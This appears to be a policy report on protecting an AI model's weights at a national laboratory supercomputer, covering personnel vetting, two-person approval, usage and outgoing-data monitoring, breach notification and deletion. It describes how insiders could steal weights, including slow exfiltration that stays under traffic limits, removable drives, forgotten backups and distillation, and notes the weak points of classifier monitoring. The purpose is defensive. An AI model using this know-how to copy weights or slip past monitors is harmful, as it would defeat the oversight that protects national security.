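In December 2024 the department issued a revised order, 470.5A, which places the analysis center inside the program, makes it report to the senior official, and gives contractors more detailed instructions. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations as implemented. The department has partially addressed the other two. It still has to finish a system for tracking recommendations from all its reviewers, and to show that it has assessed the money, staff and technology the program needs.

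GAO often closes a recommendation once the department has written a better rule. None of the seven recommendations specifically required the department to monitor every classified network, so GAO could close all seven while some networks remained unmonitored. GAO's public updates do not show whether that gap still exists. OpenAI should ask whether Venado's network in particular is fully monitored.

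### What a Q clearance covers

A Q clearance is the Energy Department's higher clearance level, comparable to Top Secret elsewhere in the government. It allows access to the most sensitive weapons information when a person's job requires it. The lower level, L, does not cover weapons data classified Secret.

*The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) describes how federal clearances work. The applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire, an investigator checks the answers and interviews people where necessary, and a government official decides whether the applicant is eligible. The investigation covers matters such as criminal records, debts and foreign ties.

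The government used to repeat background investigations of people with clearances every five to ten years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated systems regularly check databases on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, along with agency-specific information. Clearance holders must also complete a new questionnaire every five years and report certain changes, as well as risky behavior by themselves or others.

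Administrators with unescorted access to Venado almost certainly need a Q clearance, which includes continuous vetting, because the machine holds weapons data. Clearance and vetting help identify people who could be blackmailed or bribed, but they are much less useful against someone with a clean record who decides to steal. The checks also concern a person's life outside work, so they can't detect an administrator copying a file.

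Under the Code of Federal Regulations, sensitive federal jobs include those with unlimited access to areas that hold Top Secret or Q-level information. They also include jobs with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including proprietary information, if its disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The second description could closely fit someone in charge of a frontier model's weights. But the rule covers federal positions, and Venado's administrators presumably work for Triad, so a contract would have to apply the same idea to them.

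### The Human Reliability Program and the two-person rule

The Human Reliability Program covers people whose mistakes or breakdowns could be catastrophic, such as those who handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of plutonium. They need a Q clearance and also go through random drug and alcohol tests and yearly reviews by supervisors, medical staff and security officials. A supervisor who notices a problem can remove someone from the work immediately, without proving wrongdoing.

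Administering a supercomputer does not automatically put someone in the program. The program's rules center on nuclear materials, explosives and related facilities, though the department can add other positions that could seriously affect national security. It is unknown whether the department has added any of Venado's administrators. It should consider adding the few who can read the weights. Enrolling every administrator would be expensive and intrusive, and might make good ones harder to recruit.

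The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive action or to approve it. In the version GAO describes for nuclear explosives and other sensitive items, the people responsible must have an unobstructed view of each other or of the item.

A clear view of a colleague is much less useful at a keyboard. Someone can copy a file with one short command, and the person sitting beside them may not understand it or may be looking at another screen. For weights, it is better for the computer to block the command until a second person approves it from a separate account. The approver has to know enough to tell routine maintenance from theft.

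The NSA's response to Edward Snowden is a precedent for applying the two-person rule to administrators. Snowden was a system administrator for a contractor when he copied a very large number of NSA files. After he disclosed them in 2013, the agency said it would require two people for some work that administrators had been doing alone. No published Energy Department rule appears to impose this on every administrator of a classified supercomputer, though Los Alamos may require it in its internal procedures.

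Two people can also conspire, or one can approve the other's requests out of habit. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who share an authorization. Rotation makes both problems less likely, but it works only if the laboratory has enough qualified staff.

### How an engineer copied Google's secrets

AI companies must also guard against insiders, but they have fewer legal powers to investigate their staff. The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software for the company's AI data centers.

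Google had many of the usual safeguards, including guards, cameras, badge readers and logs of employees' file transfers. It limited sensitive files to people who needed them, one of whom was Linwei Ding. According to the indictment in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 500 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023.

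Meanwhile, prosecutors said, he was discussing a job with one Chinese company and founding another. He spent about five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023. In December 2023, when he was in China again, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working there.

Google noticed a new upload by Ding in early December 2023 and questioned him. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and Google did not look back far enough to find his earlier uploads. It found them at the end of the month, 19 months after the first one, once it had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

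At trial, prosecutors showed that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded it after signing the statement. Google would have done much better to suspend his access the day it questioned him.

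In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

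The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). That should worry AI companies, because a foreign intelligence service would presumably plan one much better.

Ding took design documents about chips and software, not weights. Pasting text into a notes application would not work for a terabyte of numbers, and Venado's air gap would block an upload to a personal account. But an administrator at Los Alamos would share Ding's advantages, because handling the files would be part of the job and colleagues would have little reason to question access that looked ordinary.

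### Five tiers for private companies

Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI companies sort their positions into five "sensitivity levels" by their access to protected models and critical systems. They call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearance. Each level adds duties to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Background check | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
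| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form modeled on the government's, with basic checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | More detailed checks | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on outside jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Reporting travel; accepting the two-person rule |
| 5, for weight custodians | Interviews, as at level 4 | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

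Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. In the most secure areas, two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and anyone not at level 5, including vendors' technicians, would need a continuous escort by someone who was. Companies would log what the escorted people did.

This is stricter than ordinary government practice in some ways. Thirteen months is much shorter than the five years between clearance questionnaires, although continuous vetting runs in between. The escort rule is also a good model for Venado. A technician who opens a cabinet there should have an escort who understands the hardware, because one who can't tell a memory module from a recording device won't prevent much.

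The government has more information and legal authority than a company does when screening employees. A company can use only sources legally open to it, while federal investigators can also consult law-enforcement and intelligence records. Lying to federal investigators is a crime, for which Lookman was prosecuted, whereas an employee who lies to a company usually risks only the job. A later version of the SL5 Task Force's draft *Personnel Screening* treats a formal partnership with the government as the strongest option and offers the five levels as an alternative for companies without one.

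The tiers might have helped against Ding, who concealed outside work and foreign contacts that level 3 would have required him to report. But his employment agreement already restricted outside work. Google hired him in 2019 and he began copying files three years later, so even a perfect check at hiring might have found nothing. Vetting is worth doing, but it can't replace limits on what each person can copy.

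### Why nobody knows how often insiders steal

The public figures are not enough to calculate a rate from these cases and use it to compare Los Alamos with an AI company.

The Energy Department reported about 250 insider-related security incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. In 2022 it had more than 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractors. Together, these figures give roughly one incident a year for every 530 people. But the department said most incidents were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system, so the count is a much better measure of carelessness, and of the department's willingness to record it, than of theft.

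The count of known thefts also leaves out any that nobody discovered. Suppose that a laboratory knows of two thefts in 20 years. The true total is two if it catches every thief, but probably about 20 if it catches one in ten. The cases of Lee, Quintana and Toebbe suggest that discovery depends heavily on luck, so there is no good way to choose between those figures. The government may also keep some cases secret, and a company may settle one quietly to avoid embarrassment.

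A clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose that the chance of an administrator stealing the weights were 26% a year, which would be a terrible level of risk. The chance of ten years without a theft would still be

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 5%

Ten years without a detected theft would rule out only a very high risk of theft, even if the laboratory were certain to notice every one. Venado has held o3 for less than two years. AI companies have had frontier weights for longer, but their staff, security and incentives have changed so quickly that their earlier record is weak evidence of the risk today.

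Los Alamos has a long list of embarrassing incidents partly because inspectors, auditors, courts and Congress have examined it for decades. AI companies have had much less outside scrutiny of their internal security, so the number of published cases doesn't show that the laboratory's security is worse.

### Minimum controls on administrator access

Since nobody can estimate how likely an administrator is to steal the weights, the host should make sure that no single administrator can do it alone. For a machine like Venado, that requires at least the following:

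- A short list. The laboratory should name everyone who can read the weights or grant that access, including storage staff and anyone from OpenAI, Microsoft or HPE. If it lets an AI agent administer the machine, the agent's account belongs on the list too.
- Temporary access. Administrators should get permission to read the weights for a particular task, and it should expire when the task is done. Most maintenance doesn't require it.
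- Two-person approval by the computer itself. The system should refuse to decrypt, copy or replace the weights, change the list or turn off logging until a second qualified person approves. That person should come from outside the team that runs the machine. An on-call pair can handle emergencies at night.
- Separate duties. People who manage storage and backups should not control the encryption keys, and administrators should not be able to edit the records of their own actions.
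- No private route out. The laboratory should disable unused ports, lock the cabinets and keep personal devices away from the machine. Any drive that has held the weights should stay under its control, even if the drive is broken and a vendor wants it back.
- Technical escorts. Vendor and developer staff without approved access should work under continuous supervision by someone who understands the task.
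- Stronger vetting for the people on the list. Each should have a Q clearance, and the department should decide in writing whether to enroll them in the Human Reliability Program.
- Fast removal. The laboratory should suspend access on the day a serious concern arises or a person resigns, and then review everything that person did with the weights, going back to their first access. Administrators should consent in advance to searches of their work accounts, so that nobody has to argue about a warrant while the files are still there.

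Two-person approval is the control most likely to meet resistance, because it slows work and takes up scarce experts' time. It is also the most important control until the laboratory has hardware that can keep administrators out of the weights. A system that lets one trusted person copy everything would repeat the arrangement that Lee used, and a thief with the right computers would find model weights far more useful than the files Lee copied.

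## Monitoring use and outgoing data on an air-gapped network

Even with two-person approval and a short access list, the laboratory has to monitor both use of the model and outgoing data. Monitoring use means recording what people ask and what the model answers, to catch bad answers and misuse, which can happen without a researcher touching the weights. Because an administrator can copy the weights without typing a prompt, the laboratory also has to watch for theft by measuring how much data leaves the machine and where it goes.

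Monitoring use is worth much less once the weights have leaked, because it doesn't cover stolen copies running elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. The paper addresses agreements between countries, but the reasoning also applies to a single laboratory.

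### What Claude Gov records

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much more limited safeguard that records risk scores for prompts, according to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block a request or change the model's behavior.

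The scores presumably come from a classifier, a small separate program that estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful. If an official asked Claude Gov to help track thousands of Americans, the model might refuse because of its training. If it didn't, the official would get an answer, and a high score would go into a government record. The court did not say who in the department reads the scores or whether anyone has ever acted on one.

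Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it depends on its customers to report faults. The company said in the California case that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model works well, because the company hears only what customers choose to report.

### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

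OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a much larger role for the developer. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a weapon. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls the "safety stack", and keeps full discretion over them.

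The safety stack includes classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. The company wrote that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

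OpenAI did not explain what those people can see. They might read all prompts and answers, only the prompts that a classifier has flagged, or only the problems that officials bring to them. It is also unclear whether the classifiers can block a request or only record it, and who installs their updates on a classified system. When the companies' dispute with the Pentagon was at its height, it was uncertain where OpenAI's models would run. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

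These details determine how well OpenAI can enforce the contract. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to limits based on existing law and policy. OpenAI can end it if the government breaks the terms, but it first has to find out about the violation. Language added on March 2 forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and a log of prompts may not show what the user intended.

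The California court also recounts a memo to Anthropic's staff, published by The Information, in which Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence, because he runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business. But OpenAI could easily answer the charge by publishing a description of what its cleared staff can see, and such a description is unlikely to be secret.

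### What is public about Venado

Nothing comparable is public for Venado. OpenAI did not mention logs or classifiers when it promised in January 2025 to review use cases, or when it described the deployment again in July 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention them either when it announced in August 2025 that o3 was running. Keating visited the machine but did not report who monitors its use, and officials would not let him ask the model any questions himself.

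| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's models at the Pentagon | o3 on Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Department and contractor systems | Cloud only | Government supercomputer |
| Who operates the safeguards | Not public | OpenAI | Not public |
| Whether safeguards outside the model can block a request | No | Not public | Not public |
| What the developer sees | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Not public; cleared staff "in the loop" | Not public; OpenAI reviews some use cases |

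The Pentagon terms cover a different department and a cloud service, so they don't apply to Venado. Because Venado is air-gapped, OpenAI can't run a safety stack on it from California. If Venado has classifiers, the laboratory's staff or OpenAI staff on site must run them, and every update has to cross the air gap.

OpenAI also wrote in February 2026 that it had originally held back from a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards and systems were not ready. By then o3 had been running on Venado's classified network for at least six months. OpenAI was presumably referring to Pentagon contracts, but its statement makes it harder to assume that o3 arrived with a full set of safeguards.

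A standard set might not work there anyway. Developers train classifiers to flag questions about nuclear weapons, and at Los Alamos such questions are ordinary work. Suppose that 15,000 users each send 20 prompts a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them:

15,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 3,000 false alarms a day

Checking the alarms at two minutes each would take 100 hours, or the full working day of more than 12 people. Reviewers with that workload would soon start dismissing alarms unread. The laboratory needs a classifier that flags what counts as misuse there, such as a researcher asking about a weapon outside their assignment or trying to get the model to reveal another group's data.

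### Who should read the logs

A complete log contains each user's name, the time, the prompt and the answer. On Venado, most of it is presumably classified. The log could itself be worth stealing, because weapons scientists' questions show what they don't yet know.

The most secretive arrangement is to let only the host laboratory read the logs. No logs leave the classified network, and nobody outside the government and its contractors learns what the laboratory is working on. But OpenAI then learns only about faults that users notice and report. If the model makes the same subtle mistake for 50 researchers, each may dismiss it as an isolated error or miss it entirely. The laboratory can search its logs for such patterns, but it knows less than OpenAI about how the model was meant to behave and can't compare its logs with those of other customers.

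Letting cleared OpenAI staff read the logs on site would help diagnose faults in the model. Someone who helped train o3 could recognize a familiar fault in an afternoon. But more people would then know the laboratory's secrets, including some whose employer has other customers and a commercial interest in the information. These employees also can't share what they learn with the colleagues who would train a correction.

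They can sometimes get around that by reproducing the fault with unclassified data. If o3 confuses two units of pressure in a calculation about plutonium, they can test whether it does the same for steel and, if so, send the steel example to California. This fails when the fault appears only with classified data.

The third possibility is to send out sanitized summaries, which a classification reviewer has checked for secrets. A monthly summary might list how many prompts the model refused, how often users marked an answer as wrong, and how often the service crashed. This exposes much less than the logs do, but even counts can reveal secrets. A foreign intelligence service could infer from a sudden jump in questions about one type of explosive that the laboratory had found a problem with it. The reviewer will therefore tend to remove the detail that an engineer most needs. An engineer at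 OpenAI who reads only that the model gave 40 wrong answers about materials would not know what to fix.

A developer can also miss problems even when it has access to logs. The *AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticizes AI companies over tests in which their agents broke into outside websites. The companies did not discover most of the incidents until long afterwards because they had monitored the tests inadequately. The tests ran on the companies' own systems, where no classification rules restricted monitoring.

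The best arrangement for Venado is probably for the laboratory to keep the logs and let two or three cleared OpenAI researchers read selected parts under supervision, mainly to diagnose faults. The researchers could then write the summaries with a classification reviewer. OpenAI would see enough to improve the model, but it couldn't check for itself whether the laboratory respects every agreed limit on use.

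### A physical limit on outgoing data

The SL5 draft's main barrier to removing the weights is the hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave that holds them. The limit applies to all outgoing data, regardless of who sends it or what it looks like, so Thiergart and colleagues expect it to work even if nobody notices the attempt.

A limit on outgoing data is still useful on an air-gapped network. Venado's network reaches users at three laboratories, so an administrator could copy the weights to a less protected computer without crossing the air gap, then take them from there. Wen Ho Lee's copying followed the same pattern. Placing the limit around the model itself makes the first copy very slow.

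The limit on outgoing data has to be physical because an administrator can change a software setting. A device built to send no faster than a fixed rate will stay within that rate whatever commands it receives. Someone could still replace the device or run a second cable around it, so guards need to seal and inspect it. Researchers can still give the model long documents because incoming data doesn't need the same limit.

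A one-terabyte model, or eight trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes a thousand times as long:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

Slowing the link from a gigabit to a megabit per second therefore turns an evening's theft into one that takes three months.

Ordinary conversations fit through the slower link easily. In January 2025 OpenAI put the number of scientists at the national laboratories at about 15,000, which is a generous guess for the number who use Venado. If each received 10,000 tokens of text a day, at four bytes per token, the total would be

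15,000 × 10,000 × 4 bytes = 600 megabytes a day

A one-megabit-per-second link can carry 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is 18 times the daily traffic. Even if all the traffic fell within eight working hours and peaked at three times the average for those hours, the peak would use half the link's capacity.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways for the enclave to send out less data. It can remove a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which can be much longer than the final answer. It can also combine results or extract only the part the user needs. In their more general work, Scher and Thiergart judge that this kind of limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to the machines. They wanted a group of chips to be able to send out text but not join a large training run elsewhere.

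### Where the limit would be hard to use

The method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to get out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. The assumption probably fails for Venado as a whole. Grider told Keating that the machine can simulate blowing up a weapon in a thousand different ways, and such simulations can produce files much larger than a language model. A megabit limit on the entire machine would make it useless for that work.

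Los Alamos would have to apply the limit only to the processors and storage that hold the model, give the simulations a separate route out, and prevent anyone from moving the weights between the two parts of the machine. Separating the two could be expensive and awkward on a supercomputer built to share data quickly between processors. It would be much easier to plan for this on a new machine such as Starlight.

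AI agents are another difficulty because an agent that writes code, runs it and tries again can produce far more text than a person reads. If each of the 15,000 users had an agent that sent out a million tokens a day, the agents would send 60 gigabytes a day in total, and the link would need to carry almost six megabits per second around the clock. A thief using all of a six-megabit-per-second link could copy out the one-terabyte model in about 15 days.

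The SL5 draft allows only tested and signed code inside the enclave, which conflicts with the usual solution of keeping the agent's work there and sending out only the result. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put experiments run by AI models in confined environments outside the enclave. The agent's commands would then cross the boundary and count toward the limit. A laboratory that wants to use agents on its most secret data will have to choose between a looser limit and less productive agents.

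### How to notice a slow theft

A megabit limit alone is not enough. Ninety-three days is a long time for a criminal, but the attacker in the SL5 draft may spend years on an operation. Thiergart and colleagues add bandwidth accounting for each part of the system, traffic pattern analysis, and monitoring for data hidden inside ordinary messages.

The accounting is especially useful because the limit forces a thief to choose between speed and secrecy. A thief who used the whole link would raise the day's traffic from 600 megabytes to 10.8 gigabytes, which anyone watching the total would notice. Suppose the thief instead added just 10%, or 60 megabytes a day, and nobody noticed. The table shows how long it would take to remove three files of different sizes at that rate.

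| File | One gigabit per second | One megabit per second | 60 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 46 years |
| Compressed model, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 23 years |
| Small add-on from retraining, 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 17 days |

The laboratory should also run regular exfiltration tests, as the NIST catalog calls for. In a good test, someone with an administrator's normal access would try to get out a harmless file as large as the weights, and the laboratory would record how much of it got out before anyone responded.

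### What the limit misses

A limit on the network link does not restrict removable media. Someone with a terabyte drive and an open port can carry out in one trip what would take three months to send over the link. Legitimate work adds to the risk, because anything too large for the link has to leave the enclave on encrypted drives. If staff move drives in and out every week, one more may not attract attention. Controls on ports and drives, including two-person approval, have to be at least as strict as the limit on the link.

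As the table shows, compressing the weights makes them faster to steal, though it usually makes the model worse. The small add-on file in the bottom row is more worrying. If Los Alamos adapted o3 to weapons work, it might have stored the changes in such a file instead of retraining all the weights. A foreign intelligence service that had already stolen o3 from somewhere else would then need only this file. The laboratory should protect any add-on as it protects a weapons secret, since the file is small enough to stay under a limit on outgoing data designed to stop the theft of a terabyte.

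A thief can also imitate the model without taking any weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. This is one reason Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. At 600 megabytes a day, Venado would send out about 55 billion tokens of answers a year, all of which the limit is meant to allow.

Copying ordinary o3's answers from the laboratory to imitate the model would hardly matter, because anyone could have collected such answers from OpenAI's commercial service. The danger is greater for a model that the laboratory has retrained on weapons data, because its answers could pass on what it learned. Those answers are easiest to collect from the usage log, which already holds them all. A year of answers would take up only about 220 gigabytes.

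The laboratory should therefore store records of outgoing traffic differently from records of prompts and answers. Traffic records are mostly times, accounts and file sizes, so they are small and reveal little. It can keep them for many years, which would let investigators look back much further than Google did when it first questioned Linwei Ding. The laboratory should encrypt the full text of prompts and answers, let very few people read it, and delete it once it is no longer useful for finding faults or misuse.

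### Who should receive an alarm

An alarm about outgoing data should go to security staff who don't run Venado, because the administrators who do are the most likely suspects. If only they saw the alarm, a thief among them could pass the transfer off as a backup. The alarm should reach at least two of the security staff, by a route that the administrators can't switch off.

A slow link gives security staff time to investigate an alarm. At one megabit per second, a thief could remove about 1% of a one-terabyte model in a day, so an officer can call someone and check the maintenance schedule before cutting off users at three laboratories. On a gigabit link, a thief could take the whole model before the officer finished these checks, so the system would have to cut the connection automatically and accept some false alarms. Small add-on files would need the same automatic cutoff even on the slower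 link, because they too could be gone before the officer finished.

Alarms about questions outside a researcher's assignment should go to the laboratory's counterintelligence and insider-threat staff, while alarms about dangerous or false answers should go to the team that maintains the model, which should quickly warn other users. The two need separate channels because researchers will stop reporting bad answers if they think a report will start a security investigation.

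If the security staff conclude that someone has taken the weights, they should tell the laboratory's management, NNSA and the official who authorized the system. They should tell the FBI immediately if there is any sign of espionage, even if the weights are unclassified.

### Whether the laboratory must tell OpenAI

It is unclear whether anyone would have to tell OpenAI about a breach. Most breach-notification laws protect people whose personal data has leaked, and model weights are not personal data. Incident rules for federal systems mainly require reports to the agency and to law enforcement. No published rule appears to give a software supplier a general right to hear about a breach on a classified system.

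The closest provision is an incident-reporting control in the NIST catalog, which requires an organization to share information about an incident with the supplier of the affected product. But officials tailor the controls for each classified system, and it is unknown whether they kept this one for Venado. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, refers to NIST's control on handling incidents but adds no requirements of its own for responding to a breach or telling the developer.

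OpenAI therefore needs a notification clause in its agreement with the laboratory that works even when the details of a theft are secret. OpenAI has cleared researchers who could attend a classified briefing, but they could not repeat it to uncleared colleagues who might need to act. The agreement should name a cleared person at the company with the authority to make decisions. It should also require a short unclassified notice within a few days, stating which version of the model the thief took, whether the copy was readable and whether any keys were lost. The laboratory can disclose this without describing how the thief got in.

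A reporting deadline is important because organizations delay disclosing incidents that embarrass them. In 2000, Los Alamos took about three weeks to tell its own parent department, the Department of Energy, that two hard drives were missing, and it might well take longer to tell a company.

OpenAI can't recall a stolen copy, but if it hears about the theft early, it can search its own systems for the same attacker, warn any other host that has the same version, and hold back the next delivery until the laboratory has fixed the weakness.

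Suppliers should also have to report compromises on their side, and another control in the NIST catalog calls for agreements that require this. If someone stole o3 from OpenAI, Los Alamos would need to know, because the thief could experiment privately for months to find text that makes the model give wrong answers. The thief could then plant that text in a scientific paper that a weapons researcher might give to the copy on Venado.

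## Deleting the weights and proving it

A host has to protect the weights as long as it has a readable copy, even if nobody uses the model any more. In 2026 the US government ordered officials to remove Anthropic's models from many systems, but the public record contains very little about deletion.

### The removal orders of 2026

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. According to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), the nuclear and missile-defense systems had priority, contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline,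 and the department could grant exemptions.

On March 26 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked the supply chain designation, effective April 2. On April 2 the information officer, Kirsten Davies, reissued her memo almost word for word, but without calling Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The new memo restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Davies presumably dropped the phrase to comply with the injunction, which still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate exclusion under the 2018 act, so the removal continued.

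On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyze intelligence, had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report published in Prensa Libre.

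At civilian agencies, removal often meant only blocking access. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, planned firewall blocks. After the injunction, federal workers learned they could log back in to Claude for Government (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). The weights behind that service had presumably stayed with Anthropic and its cloud suppliers.

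NNSA's pause on work with Anthropic's models came with stop-work orders to the company. Such an order normally lasts up to 90 days while the government decides whether to resume or cancel the work. It doesn't by itself require anyone to delete anything. NNSA may never have had a copy of Claude's weights. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, but the lab probably used it as an online service.

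No public account describes what happened to the weights on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael described moving work to other models, which is possible without deleting the old one. Anthropic can't check whether the weights were deleted, because it has no access to deployed copies. Its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department chose another supplier, but it is unknown whether anyone accepted.

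The department also has reasons to keep a copy. It is still in court with Anthropic and must preserve relevant evidence, and a deployed model could be evidence about the alleged backdoors. Breaking Defense pointed out that a judge could also require defense agencies to undo the removal. A cloud company could plausibly still have a dormant copy of Claude Gov.

### Listing every copy

Deletion starts with a list of where the model is used. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and report it on an online form. Finding every use was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application depends on Claude.

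A list of weights is easier in one way, since few organizations have them. But a supercomputer makes copies automatically, often without anyone deciding to keep one. The laboratory should look in at least these places:

- Active storage, where the master file is.
- The memory of every group of processors that runs the model.
- Snapshots, which are frozen views of the storage system that let staff recover files deleted by mistake. Deleting a file leaves its data in place for as long as a snapshot refers to it.
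- Tape archives and other backups.
- Staging machines and the drives that arrived with the courier.
- Test systems, including any where staff compared an old model with its replacement.
- Compressed and retrained versions, which may have different file names and owners.

Crashes and repairs can leave copies of the weights too. When a program fails, the system may save the contents of its memory to a file on a drive so engineers can study the fault, and that file can include the weights. Weights on a broken drive awaiting repair may also still be readable.

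The table shows an invented inventory for a one-terabyte model at a laboratory that runs eight copies at once and has retrained one version.

| Place | Copies | Readable without a key | How to sanitize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active storage | 1 | No | Destroy the key, then delete the file |
| Processor memory | 8 | Yes | Stop the model and cut the power |
| Snapshot | 1 | No | Destroy the key, then delete the snapshot |
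| Tape archive | 2 | One of them | Demagnetize or shred both tapes |
| Staging machine | 1 | Yes | Destroy its drive |
| Delivery drives | 1 | No | Destroy the transport key and the drives |
| Test system | 1 | Yes | Destroy its drives |
| Retrained version and its backup | 2 | No | As agreed with the developer |
| Total | 17 | | |

Suppose an overnight backup wrote the readable tape in the first week, before staff turned on encryption. A year later, they compile their list of copies from the current backup schedule, which shows only the newer tape. Every item on the list has a signature beside it, but staff have sanitized only 16 of the 17 copies and missed the readable tape.

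The old tape is still a complete model. A modern tape drive reads about 400 megabytes per second, so anyone who finds the tape can copy the weights in

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 400 megabytes per second = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

If the first backup had been encrypted with the same key as the master file, forgetting the tape would have done no harm, because destroying the key would have made the tape unreadable.

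Even careful staff are likely to miss something when there are many copies. The eight in memory disappear when the power goes off, which leaves nine on drives and tapes. If staff have a 98% chance of finding and properly sanitizing each one, and the chances are independent, the chance that they get all nine is

0.98^9 ≈ 83%

That leaves about one chance in six that at least one copy survives. The laboratory can reduce that chance by making fewer copies. It doesn't need to back up the developer's original model, since the developer can deliver a replacement within days.

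### Overwriting, destroying keys and destroying drives

Sanitization means making data on storage media unrecoverable. The government's general guide is NIST SP 800-88, which NIST last revised in September 2025. It describes three grades of sanitization. "Clearing" a drive overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach, which defeats ordinary recovery software. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even for a modern laboratory, while usually leaving the drive fit for reuse. "Destroying" it makes both the data and the drive unusable. The revised guide leaves most device-specific instructions to other standards.

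**Overwriting** replaces the old data with zeros or random numbers. Overwriting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. The method works well on a magnetic disk in good condition, but much less well on a solid-state drive. A solid-state drive's controller spreads writes across the memory chips so that they wear evenly, and it keeps some spare space that the computer can't address. When the computer overwrites a file, the controller may put the new data somewhere else and leave the old data on the chips. Many drives have a built-in command that erases the spare space too, but the user has to trust the manufacturer to have programmed it correctly.

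A supercomputer's shared storage typically spreads each large file over many drives that also hold other projects' files. Staff can't purge or shred those drives without destroying the other projects' data.

**Cryptographic erasure** avoids that problem. If staff encrypt the weights with a key they use for nothing else, they can destroy the 32-byte key and leave the terabyte of encrypted data in place. This takes seconds and makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten snapshots and tapes.

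Destroying the encryption key erases the weights only if nobody ever stored them unencrypted. NIST advises against relying on this method when a device may have held sensitive data before encryption was turned on. The laboratory also has to account for every copy of the key. Devices that store keys usually have backups, and administrators sometimes export a key during a repair. If the developer sent the file key in encrypted form, that message is a copy too, because the laboratory's private key can still decrypt it. A future quantum computer might also decrypt it if the two sides used an older encryption method.

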